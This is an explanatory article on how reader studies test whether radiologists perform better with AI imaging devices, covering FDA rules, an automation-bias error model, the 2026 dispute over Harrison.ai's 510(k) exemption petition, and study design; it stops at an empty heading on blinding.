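# Reader studies of AI in radiology: testing whether clinicians who use AI devices reduce or add risk

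## What a reader study is and which devices need one

A reader study is an experiment that measures how accurately clinicians interpret medical images. The clinicians, called readers, examine a set of X-rays, mammograms or scans, usually stored ones, and judge each one, for example by saying whether a tumour is present and how suspicious the image looks. The investigators score these judgements against a reference standard, the best available determination of whether the disease was present, which may come from a biopsy, later follow-up of the patient or a panel of experts. In a study of an AI device, the readers interpret the same kind of cases with and without the software's output, and the investigators compare the two sets of scores. Most such studies are multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies, in which several readers each interpret many cases, to account for differences in radiologists'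 skill and in the difficulty of the images. A questionnaire about whether radiologists like the software is not a reader study, because it doesn't measure how accurately they interpret images.

Reader studies matter to regulators because companies sell most imaging AI as an aid to clinicians, who still make the diagnosis. The accuracy of that diagnosis depends on how the clinician and the software perform together.

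### From the X-ray to the signed report

A patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. A radiographer takes a chest X-ray, and the hospital's image archive stores it and adds it to the radiologist's worklist, behind the other scans that came in that morning. Some time later the radiologist opens the X-ray, reads the referring doctor's note, compares the image with older ones, looks for anything abnormal, decides what it probably is, dictates a report and signs it.

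Triage software (CADt) analyses an X-ray when it arrives, before a radiologist reads it. If the software finds signs of something urgent, such as a collapsed lung, it alerts the radiologist that this case should come first. X-rays without an alert wait their normal turn. US regulations, published online in the eCFR, do not allow triage software to point to a location in the image or remove any case from the queue.

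Detection software (CADe) is used once someone is looking at the image. It marks places that may be abnormal, such as a possible lung nodule (a small round spot that is sometimes an early cancer), and the radiologist decides what each mark means. Diagnostic software (CADx) helps with that decision. For a nodule that the radiologist has already found, it might give a score for how likely cancer is. Some products do both jobs, such as qCT Lung for CT scans, which Qure.ai announced in *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026). It finds nodules between 4 and 30 mm across and describes their texture, outline and calcification.

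The radiologist signs the report whichever of these products the hospital has bought, but the software's mistakes cause different harm at each stage. If triage software misses a collapsed lung, the patient's care is delayed. If detection software fails to mark a nodule, the radiologist may take the lack of a mark as reassurance and miss a cancer they would have seen without the software. This is automation bias, the tendency to give automated output too much weight and so repeat its errors.

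### How to score a reader

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 chest X-rays, and the reference standard confirms a nodule in 100 of them.

| | Nodule present | No nodule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader reports a nodule | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Reader reports none | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the reader catches, which in the table is 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly leaves alone, 810 of 900, or 90%. Neither figure depends directly on how common the disease is, which helps because investigators often put far more diseased cases into a study than a hospital would see (enrichment). The share of positive reports that are right does depend on how common the disease is. In the table, it is 80 of 170, or about 47%. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had a nodule, the same reader would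 catch 8 and raise 99 false alarms, so about 7% of positive reports would be right.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how cautious the reader is. A radiologist who reports every faint shadow will catch more nodules and raise more false alarms than an equally skilled colleague who reports only obvious shadows. To separate skill from caution, investigators ask readers for a rating, say from 0 to 100, instead of a yes or no. They then calculate the sensitivity and specificity at each possible cut-off and plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity). The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The cautious radiologist and the less cautious one may be at different points on the same curve.

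The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. If a reader rates two diseased cases 90 and 40, and three healthy ones 60, 20 and 10, there are six possible pairs. The diseased case has the higher rating in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC summarizes the whole curve, so it doesn't show the threshold readers use to call a case diseased. An AI device could make every radiologist in a hospital quicker to call cases suspicious, leading to more biopsies, without changing the AUC.

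### Accurate software, accurate clinicians, healthier patients

A standalone test measures how accurate the software is with no clinician involved. The company runs the software on a set of images and scores the output against the reference standard. Once the images and reference standard exist, the test mostly takes computing time, so it can include many hospitals, scanner models and kinds of patient.

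It cannot show whether a clinician becomes more accurate with the software. Suppose the radiologist in the table uses a detection device that marks 90 of the 100 nodules, including 15 of the 20 that the radiologist had missed. The radiologist accepts only 6 of those 15 marks, and misses 4 nodules that they would have caught unaided, because the software left them unmarked. The radiologist's sensitivity rises from 80% to 82%, although the software alone scores 90%. These numbers are invented, but in general the benefit is what readers gain from correct output minus what they lose to wrong output. Both depend on how people behave, so measuring the benefit requires a reader study.

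Patients may not benefit even when the reading improves. The extra nodules found may be harmless, or nobody may act on them. Qure.ai, which sells a follow-up product, says that US doctors identify more than 1.6 million lung nodules each year and that up to half never get the follow-up that guidelines recommend. An outcome study, which follows real patients through their care, is needed to show whether they live longer or avoid illness or a return to hospital.

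Outcome studies are very rare. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study in PLOS Digital Health, in which US and Canadian researchers reviewed all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared through its main route by 5 December 2025. They found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. They could link 34 to a registered prospective trial of any kind, and industry led 32 of those. The researchers searched a database of medical papers and followed the trial links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed some trials that hospitals ran independently, but the share of devices tested would be tiny even if they had missed most of them.

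### How a device reaches the US market

The FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025) describes the three classes into which US law sorts devices. Class I devices need to meet only general controls, the basic rules for all devices. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device, such as specified tests or label contents. Class III devices, the riskiest, need premarket approval, for which the company must supply its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most class II devices enter the market through a 510(k), a notification named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company may not sell the device until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the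 predicate. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate can go through De Novo classification, in which the FDA creates a new device type, usually with special controls. Later products of that type can use the first as their predicate.

All the CADe, CADx and CADt devices described above are now class II. Detection software for mammograms, breast ultrasound, lung nodules and dental X-rays was class III until FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved it to class II. According to an FDA database entry, clearance took about three months for Annalise Enterprise, a triage product that Harrison.ai submitted on 28 November 2025 and FDA cleared on 3 March 2026.

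To clear an imaging aid through the 510(k) route, a company must show that the device resembles an older product and also meet special controls, which include the requirement for evidence about readers. Press accounts often mention only the first requirement.

### What the rules require of each device type

The four relevant rules stand in Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR).

| Section | Device type | What the manufacturer must show |
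|---|---|---|
| 892.2060 | CADx for lesions suspicious of cancer | Readers perform better with the device; standalone results as well |
| 892.2070 | CADe ("medical image analyzers") | Readers perform better with the device; standalone performance as well |
| 892.2090 | Combined detection and diagnosis | Assisted reading is better at detection, diagnosis or both; separate standalone results |
| 892.2080 | CADt | Triage is effective, for example because urgent images get a faster review; standalone results |

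The manufacturer of a detection or diagnosis aid therefore has to show that the device improves its users' performance, even if the device is accurate on its own. The section on combined devices, which the FDA added to the code in June 2025, has the strictest requirements for the readers in the test, who must match the intended users in clinical training, certification and years of experience.

However, none of the four sections requires every manufacturer to run a reader study. The CADx section requires improved reader performance without naming a method. The sections on CADe and on combined devices list standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and a reader study, "as applicable". A reader study is the direct way to show that readers improve, and the FDA generally expects a test with users when a clinician has to interpret the output. But the wording lets a manufacturer argue from a comparison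 with an earlier device, and good standalone results against that device can reduce the need for new clinical testing. Detection and diagnosis aids therefore need evidence of better reading, and a new reader study is the usual but not the only source of it. The FDA gives more detail, including how to recruit readers and select cases, in guidance that does not bind manufacturers. It added a draft on AI-enabled devices to this guidance in January 2025.

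Triage software is exempt from the reader study requirement. In principle it changes only the order in which radiologists see images, so its manufacturer has to show that it picks out the right cases and that this saves time. The time saved depends on the hospital as well as the software, because reordering doesn't help a radiologist whose worklist is empty. But a radiologist who opens an image after an alert already knows what the software suspects, and the rule does not require anyone to test how that knowledge affects the reading.

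A product's type depends on the use its maker claims for it, so one company's products can require quite different tests. a2z Radiology AI (2026) sells software in the European Union that detects 182 findings on CT scans and helps draft the radiologist's report. That product is not cleared in the United States, where the company offers three devices for triage of abdominal and pelvic CT.

In 2025, Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let companies skip the 510(k) for new devices of all four types if they already held a suitable clearance and promised monitoring after sale. A clearance for any one of the three detection and diagnosis types would have covered the other two. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency answered that a device that searches an image and a device that scores a finding the user has already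 picked out need different methods of evaluation, so experience with one does not carry over to the other. The agency also said that, for one type of computer-aided device over several years, it had first put on hold every submission it eventually cleared, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of those manufacturers had earlier authorisations. This is fairly strong evidence that the review catches problems, although it is the FDA's account of its own work.

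### How many devices there are

The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology. Across all specialties, 1,553 came through the 510(k) pathway, 40 through De Novo classification and 21 through premarket approval. The list is slightly out of date, since according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), that update was dated 4 September but its latest decision was from 29 June. IntuitionLabs also reports that the FDA finds entries by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and does not call the list comprehensive.

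Not all of the 1,230 radiology devices have evidence about readers. Besides triage software, radiology includes products that measure structures in an image or guide the person operating the scanner, and these fall under other sections of the code with other tests. One such section, for measurement software, requires the manufacturer to report how far the algorithm's output is from the right answer, but does not mention reader performance.

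## The argument that a qualified radiologist controls the risk of AI errors

Many people in radiology regard the clinician who signs the report as the main protection against AI errors. The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2025), a professional body for more than 40,000 doctors and medical physicists, made this argument in an April 2025 letter to the FDA about the agency's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The college wrote that whoever interprets a device's output should be qualified to provide the same medical service without it. That person then serves as the "immediate risk mitigation" between the output and the patient.

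Suppose the software marks a spot on a chest X-ray where a rib crosses a blood vessel, and labels it a nodule. A radiologist who has seen many such shadows dismisses the mark. If the software misses a real nodule, the radiologist still examines the whole image and may find it. A doctor with no training in imaging has little basis for questioning the output, so the error is more likely to affect the patient. The college added that such a user could not notice subtle inaccuracies, including those that appear when the software's performance drifts after installation. It asked the FDA to make companies publish the minimum qualifications they recommend for people who interpret the output. Public documents often describe these qualifications vaguely.

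There are good reasons to expect a radiologist to catch AI errors. The radiologist has the referral note and the patient's older scans, which the software may not use. People and software also tend to fail on different images, so one can catch what the other misses. However, the argument holds only if the radiologist reads as well with the output on the screen as without it. A qualification is evidence that someone can interpret an image unaided, but it is much weaker evidence that they will keep to their own opinion after seeing a confident wrong answer. In experiments, readers have often failed to do so.

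### Where the radiologist fits in ISO 14971

"Risk mitigation" is part of managing device safety, and the main reference for this is ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A manufacturer works out how its device could hurt someone, estimates each risk, and adds risk controls (measures that lower the probability or severity of harm) until the remaining risk is acceptable.

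A radiologist who finds a tumour the software failed to mark prevents the harm, so in the everyday sense the ACR is right that the radiologist lowers the risk.

However, the standard ranks risk controls by priority. Manufacturers must first look for an inherently safer design, such as software that makes fewer errors. They must then consider protective measures in the device or its manufacture, such as a check that withholds the result when an image is too blurred to analyse. Information for safety, such as warnings and instructions, and user training come last.

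A radiologist's vigilance is near the bottom of this ranking. The manufacturer can't build it into the software. It can state in the labelling who should use the software, warn them that the output may be wrong and offer them training, but these measures all depend on a busy person acting on them in every case. Relying on the user doesn't breach the standard, because nobody can design every error out of software that reads images. But the manufacturer should first look for ways to make the errors rarer or easier to catch. For instance, software can be designed to hide its marks until the radiologist has recorded an opinion, which gives that opinion some protection from the software's influence.

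ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that each control works and to check whether it creates new risks. If the control is a person who is supposed to catch wrong output, the manufacturer must find out how often that person catches it. These requirements are now more directly relevant to US devices. The American College of Radiology (2026) noted in a later comment to the FDA that the agency's new quality rule took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates a companion standard, ISO 13485, which refers manufacturers to ISO 14971 for risk management.

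### Counting errors with and without the device

A simple model can show what must be true for the argument to hold. In this model, each case has one right answer, and the AI and the clinician each get it right or wrong. Five quantities then determine whether the device adds or removes errors. The values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Share of all cases in which the AI is wrong | 0.20 |
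| r | Where the AI is wrong: share that the clinician would get right alone | 0.90 |
| m | Of those: share in which the clinician switches to the AI's wrong answer | 0.30 |
| u | Where the AI is right: share that the clinician would get wrong alone | 0.08 |
| c | Of those: share in which the clinician switches to the AI's right answer | 0.40 |

The AI is wrong and the clinician would have been right in a share w·r of all cases. The clinician follows the AI in a share m of these, which adds w·r·m errors. In a share (1 − w)·u of cases, the AI is right and the clinician would have been wrong. The clinician accepts the correction in a share c of these, which removes (1 − w)·u·c errors. So, per case:

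Change in errors = w·r·m − (1 − w)·u·c

For 1,000 cases, the invented values give these results.

| | Cases | Clinician's errors without AI | Clinician's errors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, clinician right alone | 180 | 0 | 54 |
| AI wrong, clinician wrong alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| AI right, clinician wrong alone | 64 | 64 | 38.4 |
| AI right, clinician right alone | 736 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 84 | 112.4 |

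The AI alone makes 200 errors, the clinician alone makes 84, and the two together make about 112. The clinician therefore prevents about 88 of the errors that would occur if a hospital let the AI decide alone, but makes about 28 more errors with the device than without it.

Both statements are true, and much of the dispute about reader studies comes from using different baselines. The ACR compares a radiologist who checks the software's output with software that nobody checks. In its special controls for detection and diagnosis aids, the FDA asks whether readers improve, so it compares a radiologist using the device with the same radiologist working without it. The FDA's comparison is the relevant one for a patient whose X-ray a radiologist would have read anyway.

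The device leaves the total number of errors unchanged when the two terms are equal, which happens when m = (1 − w)·u·c / (w·r). With these values, m is 0.0256 / 0.18, or about 0.14. A clinician who gives up a correct opinion in fewer than about one in seven of these cases makes fewer errors with the device. At m = 0.05, for example, the total falls from 84 errors to about 67.

Better readers have a lower break-even point because they make fewer mistakes for the device to correct and have more correct opinions that it could wrongly change. If r is 0.95 and u is 0.04, with everything else the same, m has to stay below about 0.07.

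A less qualified user can give the opposite result. For example, a doctor with no imaging training might have r = 0.60, u = 0.30, m = 0.60 and c = 0.70 (again invented). This doctor makes 320 errors per 1,000 cases alone and 224 with the device, so a study of improvement would strongly favour the device. But the AI would make only 200 errors with nobody checking it, so the ACR is right that this user is no safeguard. The radiologist with 112 errors is a safeguard but would fail the same study.

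The model doesn't require the AI's errors and the clinician's to be independent, because r and u describe how the clinician does when the AI is wrong and when it is right. It does assume that correct output never spoils a correct reading and that wrong output never leads to a right one, although a misplaced mark could lead the clinician to notice a nearby tumour. It also counts all errors equally. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan, so a device that prevented one missed cancer but caused two unnecessary scans could be worth having even though it increased the total number of errors. The five quantities may also not stay fixed. If the AI becomes more accurate, its users may check it less, so m could rise while w falls.

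### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 Rubrum Advising, a consulting firm, petitioned the FDA for an exemption from 510(k) review on behalf of Harrison.ai, an Australian company that sells AI for chest X-rays and brain CT. The proposed rule change included the idea of the qualified user. The FDA published a notice of the petition in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 December. Under the proposal, a triage clearance would have counted only towards other triage products.

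In exchange, manufacturers would have accepted new special controls. According to the American College of Radiology (ACR), these included a plan for monitoring the product after sale, AI results that a hospital could export, and instructions that users could open inside the software. Manufacturers would also have had to limit distribution of an exempt device to sites with a training programme for it. The programme had to distinguish qualified end users, meaning people qualified and trained to interpret the images without the device. This definition closely matches the user the ACR had described in April 2025, and the college said the petition cited its positions accurately.

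The petition would have kept all the existing special controls, including "improved reader performance" for detection and diagnosis aids. But the manufacturer would have decided for itself whether its evidence met them, and the FDA would not have checked before the product went on sale. The company wanted that freedom partly so it could choose other kinds of test. In a passage in Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, it gave the example of studies that cover many findings at once, which it considered closer to clinical practice.

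Harrison.ai's main reason for the petition was a gap between the AI products available in the United States and those available in other countries. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports the company's argument that manufacturers often cut their products down for the US market and seek clearance for a few narrow tasks. Harrison.ai sells software elsewhere that looks for more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, which the company published after the FDA's decision, projects a US shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the country. A rural hospital may take a chest X-ray at night that nobody reads until much later, and a comprehensive product might flag something in the meantime.

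These are a company's figures in support of its own case, but the point about delay is a serious one. Keeping a good device off the market has a cost, which the error model can express. At m = 0.05, every 1,000 cases that radiologists read without the device contain about 17 errors that it would have prevented. And if no radiologist is available, the baseline of 84 errors isn't available either. The right comparison may then be with a late reading, or with one by a doctor who has little training in imaging. (An exemption limited to qualified users would not have put the device in that doctor's hands, though it could have helped a distant radiologist to get through more cases.)

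Other vendors supported the petition. Lunit told the FDA that repeating the 510(k) process for every small update or new type of lesion brought "diminishing returns for safety" while raising costs. Quibim argued that narrow clearances leave US clinicians with tools for isolated tasks, even though radiologists look at the whole image. Quibim supported the petition only if it came with stronger safeguards, including training for qualified users.

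### The proposal to replace reader studies with standalone tests

In its comment of February 2026, the ACR listed changes that the FDA should make if it granted the petition, and one went further than the petition. If the FDA required the main users to be people who can interpret images independently, the ACR wrote, the relevance of reader improvement studies "may diminish", because these users already have the expertise that the rules assume. The FDA could then revise the special controls to replace the requirement that readers improve with criteria for standalone performance.

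In its April 2025 letter, the American College of Radiology suggested eliminating reader improvement studies in exchange for monitoring devices after sale. Yet in the same letter, the college asked the FDA for more detail and examples on how to assess the performance of the "human-device team".

Replacing reader studies with standalone tests and monitoring has advantages. Monitoring continues for as long as the device is in use, while a reader study takes place once, with a limited number of readers and stored images. The study's result can go out of date when the hospital changes its scanners or the company updates the software. Standalone tests can also cover a wider range of patients, which matters if the biggest danger is software that fails on patients unlike those in its training data.

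A strict enough standalone criterion could guarantee a benefit without anyone measuring how readers respond to wrong output. If r, u and c stay at their values in the first table and the AI is wrong in 8% of cases, about as often as the radiologist alone, the break-even m rises to about 0.41. The radiologist could then follow many of the wrong outputs and still make fewer errors with the device than without it. If the AI were wrong in fewer than about 3.4% of cases, the device would reduce errors even if the radiologist followed every wrong output.

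But this calculation takes u and c as known, and a standalone test measures only w. A device that is right 97% of the time does nothing for patients if it is right only on easy cases that the radiologist also gets right, or if radiologists dismiss its corrections. The college's reason for dropping the requirement is also weak, because expertise raises r and lowers u, but neither change makes m small. Together they make the device harder to justify, since the expert has more correct readings to lose by following it.

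Monitoring would fill some of this gap, but it would probably miss cases where the AI misleads the radiologist. Suppose a registry scores each AI result against the radiologist's signed report. In the first example, the AI is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, and the radiologist signs a report that agrees with the wrong output in 74 of those. In 54 of the 74, the radiologist gave up a correct opinion, and in the other 20 they would have been wrong anyway. The registry would record all 74 as AI successes. Finding these errors would require comparing the reports with biopsies, later scans or an independent reading, which costs much more.

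The college also has an interest in the outcome. Its members would be the qualified users, and it runs Assess-AI, a national registry that it offered as an example of the monitoring it wanted. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and much of the rest of its comment gave reasons for caution. The college had asked its members about the petition in January 2026, and radiologists who replied doubted that one clearance shows a manufacturer is ready to build a different product. They worried that new devices might arrive faster than the FDA could find and correct problems. They also expected hospitals to take over the work of checking devices without being paid for it. Large institutions might manage this, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer.

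To limit these risks, the college suggested that a prior clearance should count only for closely related products. A company with a cleared detection device for chest X-rays, which are flat images, should not get an exemption for a device that reads three-dimensional chest CT scans. A company with a cleared detection device for chest CT might reasonably get an exemption for a device that reads abdominal CT.

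### Objections to the exemption

Most of the organisations that commented were against the petition. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which has over 52,000 members, accepted that the company had identified real problems but opposed its solution. RSNA (2026) wrote that radiology AI may fail silently. A broken infusion pump may stop or sound an alarm, whereas software that misses a tumour produces an ordinary-looking result, and the only sign of the error is a diagnosis that comes too late.

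RSNA also disputed the assumption that a company's earlier clearance is good evidence for its next product. A model's performance depends on its training data, the type of scan, the patients and how common the disease is among them, so success with mammograms is weak evidence of success with lung nodules. The society argued that the exemption would make doctors rely on trust in the developer instead of the evidence they rely on now. It preferred to strengthen predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates and the FDA authorises them in a single review. RSNA wanted the agency to make these plans mandatory and to let clinicians, as well as vendors, report failures directly.

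The Coalition for Health AI, which represents nearly 3,000 organisations, said that the current system works because it filters out weak algorithms. RevealDx, a vendor that had won a clearance that same month, also opposed the petition and argued that diagnosis products in particular should not get such leeway. The disagreement was therefore not simply between companies and doctors, although an established vendor may also gain from rules that slow its competitors.

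The National Center for Health Research, a think tank, raised the objection that bears most directly on the qualified user. Under the FDA's policy, one factor in favour of exempting a device is that users will readily detect any change that could affect its safety, by visual examination or routine testing, before it causes harm. (A device also meets this factor if such a change would not materially raise the risk of injury or misdiagnosis.) The centre's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) argues that visual examination is irrelevant to these devices and that routine testing would reveal a problem only after it had harmed too many patients.

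The centre cited older detection software for mammograms as a warning. Hospitals adopted it widely before there was good evidence that it helped patients. Later evaluations found more recalls and false positives without a clear reduction in deaths, even though radiologists were also reading the mammograms.

### Why the FDA refused

The FDA explained its April 2026 refusal in a 16-page letter. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reported that the agency refused both because an exemption would not serve the public and because the law did not allow it. Observers had not assumed this outcome. Aguilar (2026), in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, noted that the Trump administration had told the agency to remove barriers for health AI companies, and that the new head of the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence had once worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary.

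The petition argued, as the ACR does, that licensed radiologists readily detect changes that could affect a device's safety, either by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA did not accept this argument. It replied that, for an individual patient, it may not be clear whether the reader's and the device's findings match the true state of the disease until the output has led to a misdiagnosis. Carey reports the FDA's example.

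Suppose AI software marks a region of a woman's screening mammogram as suspicious. The radiologist can see the region but often cannot tell from images alone whether it is cancer, and the standard of care is then to take a biopsy. In such cases, the radiologist cannot be certain whether the mark is a true or false positive without the biopsy. If the mark was wrong, the patient has had a needless biopsy, which is part of the harm that the radiologist's review was meant to prevent.

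Missed cancers are harder still to notice. If neither the software nor the radiologist detects a cancer, the error may be discovered only when a tumour is found a year or two later. Changes in the software's accuracy are also difficult for one radiologist to spot. If 5 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a radiologist who reads 4,000 mammograms a year would encounter 20 cancers. An update that raised the software's miss rate from 10% to 15% would cause it to miss 3 of those cancers instead of 2. No radiologist could distinguish that from bad luck, but the same change across a country would affect many women.

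Someone defending this argument could fairly reply that the radiologist only has to reach the same conclusion they would have reached alone, even if they don't know that the output is wrong. The patient is then no worse off than before the hospital bought the device. The radiologist would have been uncertain about the suspicious region even without the software.

That reply is sound, but it replaces the claim that radiologists detect the device's errors with the claim that wrong output doesn't change their decisions. In the model, this means that m is close to zero. Years of training cannot establish that about a particular device. Establishing it requires showing radiologists the device's output, including the wrong output, and comparing their readings with and without it.

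The company had also pointed out that the devices had led to few reports of harm. According to Aguilar, the FDA answered that adverse event reports do not capture performance failures such as false positives, and that its own review may be part of the reason for the low numbers. The ACR's comment helps explain why the reports miss performance failures. The FDA's database of device problems relies on voluntary reporting, and a radiologist who disagrees with the AI rarely stops work to file a report. They write their own conclusion in the radiology report and move on. If the radiologist follows a wrong output instead, there may be nobody who knows that an error happened. A small number of adverse event reports is therefore weak evidence that the devices are either safe or unsafe.

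The agency also objected to the monitoring plans because the manufacturer would judge the risk of its own device and decide what to do about it. The petition included no way for the FDA to evaluate a company's plan. The agency recommended that companies wanting to update their products more easily use predetermined change control plans and talk with its staff early.

Harrison.ai replied that change control plans don't address the main problem, because a product that covers many findings still needs the same evidence. The FDA had placed holds on every submission for one type of device, which it attributed to faulty testing. The company took the holds as a sign that the FDA should reconsider its expectations. Both could be partly right. If every applicant falls short, including those that have succeeded before, the requirements may be unclear or badly suited to the products, but the tests may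 also be inadequate.

The company also endorsed a suggestion from the public comments that standalone studies should become the main evidence "in lieu of MRMC studies". It argued that reader studies are expensive and often unlike real practice, whereas clinicians routinely verify what the AI recommends. The cost argument is strong for a product with 100 findings, because a reader study would need enough cases of each one. But the company also assumes that clinicians' checks catch the AI's errors, which is what a reader study tests.

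The denial left the special controls unchanged, but the FDA still takes the user's expertise into account when it considers newer products. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper describes a possible framework that grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software for patients may need tighter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise errors. The user's expertise would therefore affect how much scrutiny a device gets, but it would not replace the evidence.

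Some of these products will be harder for a radiologist to check than a mark on an image, because they draft the radiology report itself and the radiologist has to notice what a fluent draft leaves out. The FDA has granted several such tools breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists two for chest X-rays, from Cognita and Aidoc, and *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) adds one from the November petitioner.

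## How a reader study of an AI device is designed

A reader study can make a device look more or less useful than it is, depending on which images the researchers choose, who reads them and when the AI output appears. US manufacturers of detection software (CADe) can follow FDA's guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which also covers the detection part of combined devices but not diagnosis or triage software.

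A hypothetical device circles possible lung nodules on chest X-rays of adults. The manufacturer wants US radiologists to see the circles as soon as they open an image (concurrent reading). The alternative is second reading, in which radiologists finish an ordinary search before switching the circles on. The team has to choose between the two first, because the study should imitate how radiologists will use the device. The size and number of the circles can also affect the result, so the version used in the study has to match the product.

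The team then writes a protocol that fixes the hypothesis, the outcome measures and the statistical analysis before anyone reads an image. Otherwise the team could try several analyses and report only the most favorable one. The FDA recommends that manufacturers ask for its comments on the protocol before the study begins.

### Which images to include

The most realistic study is a field test, in which radiologists use the device on patients as they arrive. But if one chest X-ray in 100 shows a nodule, a field test needs about 10,000 patients to include 100 nodules. Researchers can instead use 300 stored X-rays, 100 with a nodule and 200 without. Raising the share of X-rays with a nodule in this way is called enrichment, and the FDA accepts an enriched set of stored cases as a possible substitute for a field test.

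To avoid picking convenient images, the team gathers every eligible X-ray from five hospitals over one year, then draws its 300 at random from those with and without nodules. The images without nodules need as much care as the others. If the team left out patients with old scars, or with ribs and vessels that cross on the image, the software would have little to circle by mistake, and its false alarms would look rarer than they are.

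The team may also include a higher proportion of small, faint nodules than a hospital would see. The FDA encourages this stress testing because it shows how the device performs in important groups of patients and needs fewer cases. However, it can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose the device raises readers' sensitivity by 8 percentage points for small nodules and by 1 point for large ones. If 30% of nodules are small in practice but 70% are small in the study, the average gain will be 3.1 points in practice and 5.9 points in the study. Reporting the results by nodule size lets a hospital recalculate the average for its own patients.

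The FDA advises against enriching the set with cases chosen by how well the device performs on them. If the team chose nodules it knew the software could find, a good result would be almost certain. Software that rejects unreadable images can cause a less obvious version of this problem. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023) point out that some of the rejected images may be of good quality but hard to interpret, so a device that rejects more images can look more accurate. They recommend recalculating the results with every rejected image counted as an error. If the nodule software rejects 5 of the 100 nodule images and marks the nodule in 86 of the other 95, its standalone sensitivity is 91% without the rejected images and 86% with them. In the reader study, the rejected images should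 stay in the assisted arm, shown without circles, since a radiologist would still have to read them.

The software must not have been trained on the test images. Otherwise, the software and the readers it assists will do better in the study than at a new hospital. The same bias can arise when a manufacturer tests one version after another on the same images and keeps the version that scores best. Chen and colleagues say that randomly splitting one hospital's images into a training set and a test set is not enough, because the two sets are too similar. The nodule team takes its test images from hospitals that supplied no training data and freezes the software before the study starts. If the manufacturer wants to reuse the images for a later version, the FDA recommends keeping the developers away from them, logging every access, limiting how many times each case is used and recruiting new readers.

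### Who decides which patients have a nodule

An X-ray flattens the chest into a single image, so a CT scan from around the same time is a better reference standard than another look at the X-ray. The team gives the X-ray, the CT scan and any biopsy result to a panel of three chest radiologists, who each outline the nodules they find. A nodule counts if two of the three agree. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they combine the panel's opinions and says panel members should not also be readers in the study.

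The panel that sets the reference standard should not see the software's circles. If it did, it might accept some doubtful circles as nodules, which would make the device look more accurate than it is. A panel without CT scans could cause the opposite error. If its members overlook a real nodule, the patient is recorded as healthy, and a reader who finds the nodule with the device's help is scored as raising a false alarm. The team should not simply drop the cases on which the panel disagrees, because these are often the hard ones.

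Relying on CT scans can also bias the study, because doctors often order a CT scan after seeing something suspicious on an X-ray. A study limited to patients with CT scans would therefore include few of the nodules that radiologists overlooked, which are the ones the software is supposed to find, and would probably understate the software's benefit. For patients without a CT scan, the team checks whether a nodule or cancer was found in the next two years. The team also decides in advance whether to count nodules that appear on CT but can't be seen on the X-ray even in hindsight, because counting them lowers sensitivity in both arms.

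### Choosing and training the readers

The readers should resemble the people who will use the device. Twelve chest specialists from one university hospital would be a poor guide to how general radiologists in small towns perform. The team recruits 12 certified radiologists from eight hospitals. They have 2 to 30 years of experience, and only a few specialise in the chest. A study of trainees could overstate the benefit for certified radiologists, because trainees may make more mistakes for the software to correct. The number of readers needed depends partly on how much they differ from one another. Each of the 12 reads all 300 images, a fully crossed design that gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

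Before the study, the readers learn what the software marks and what it doesn't. They practise using the software and the rating scale on 20 X-rays that are not in the test set. With too little practice, readers would still be learning during their first assisted cases, and the study would understate the software's benefit. If the trainer showed only the software's successes, readers might trust it too much.

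The instructions can also bias the result. Suppose readers first interpret an image without the software and then, after seeing its circles, may add nodules but not withdraw any. Whatever the software does, assisted sensitivity can't be lower than unassisted sensitivity, and specificity can't improve. The FDA asks manufacturers to show that such rules make sense in clinical practice.

### Blinding and scoring

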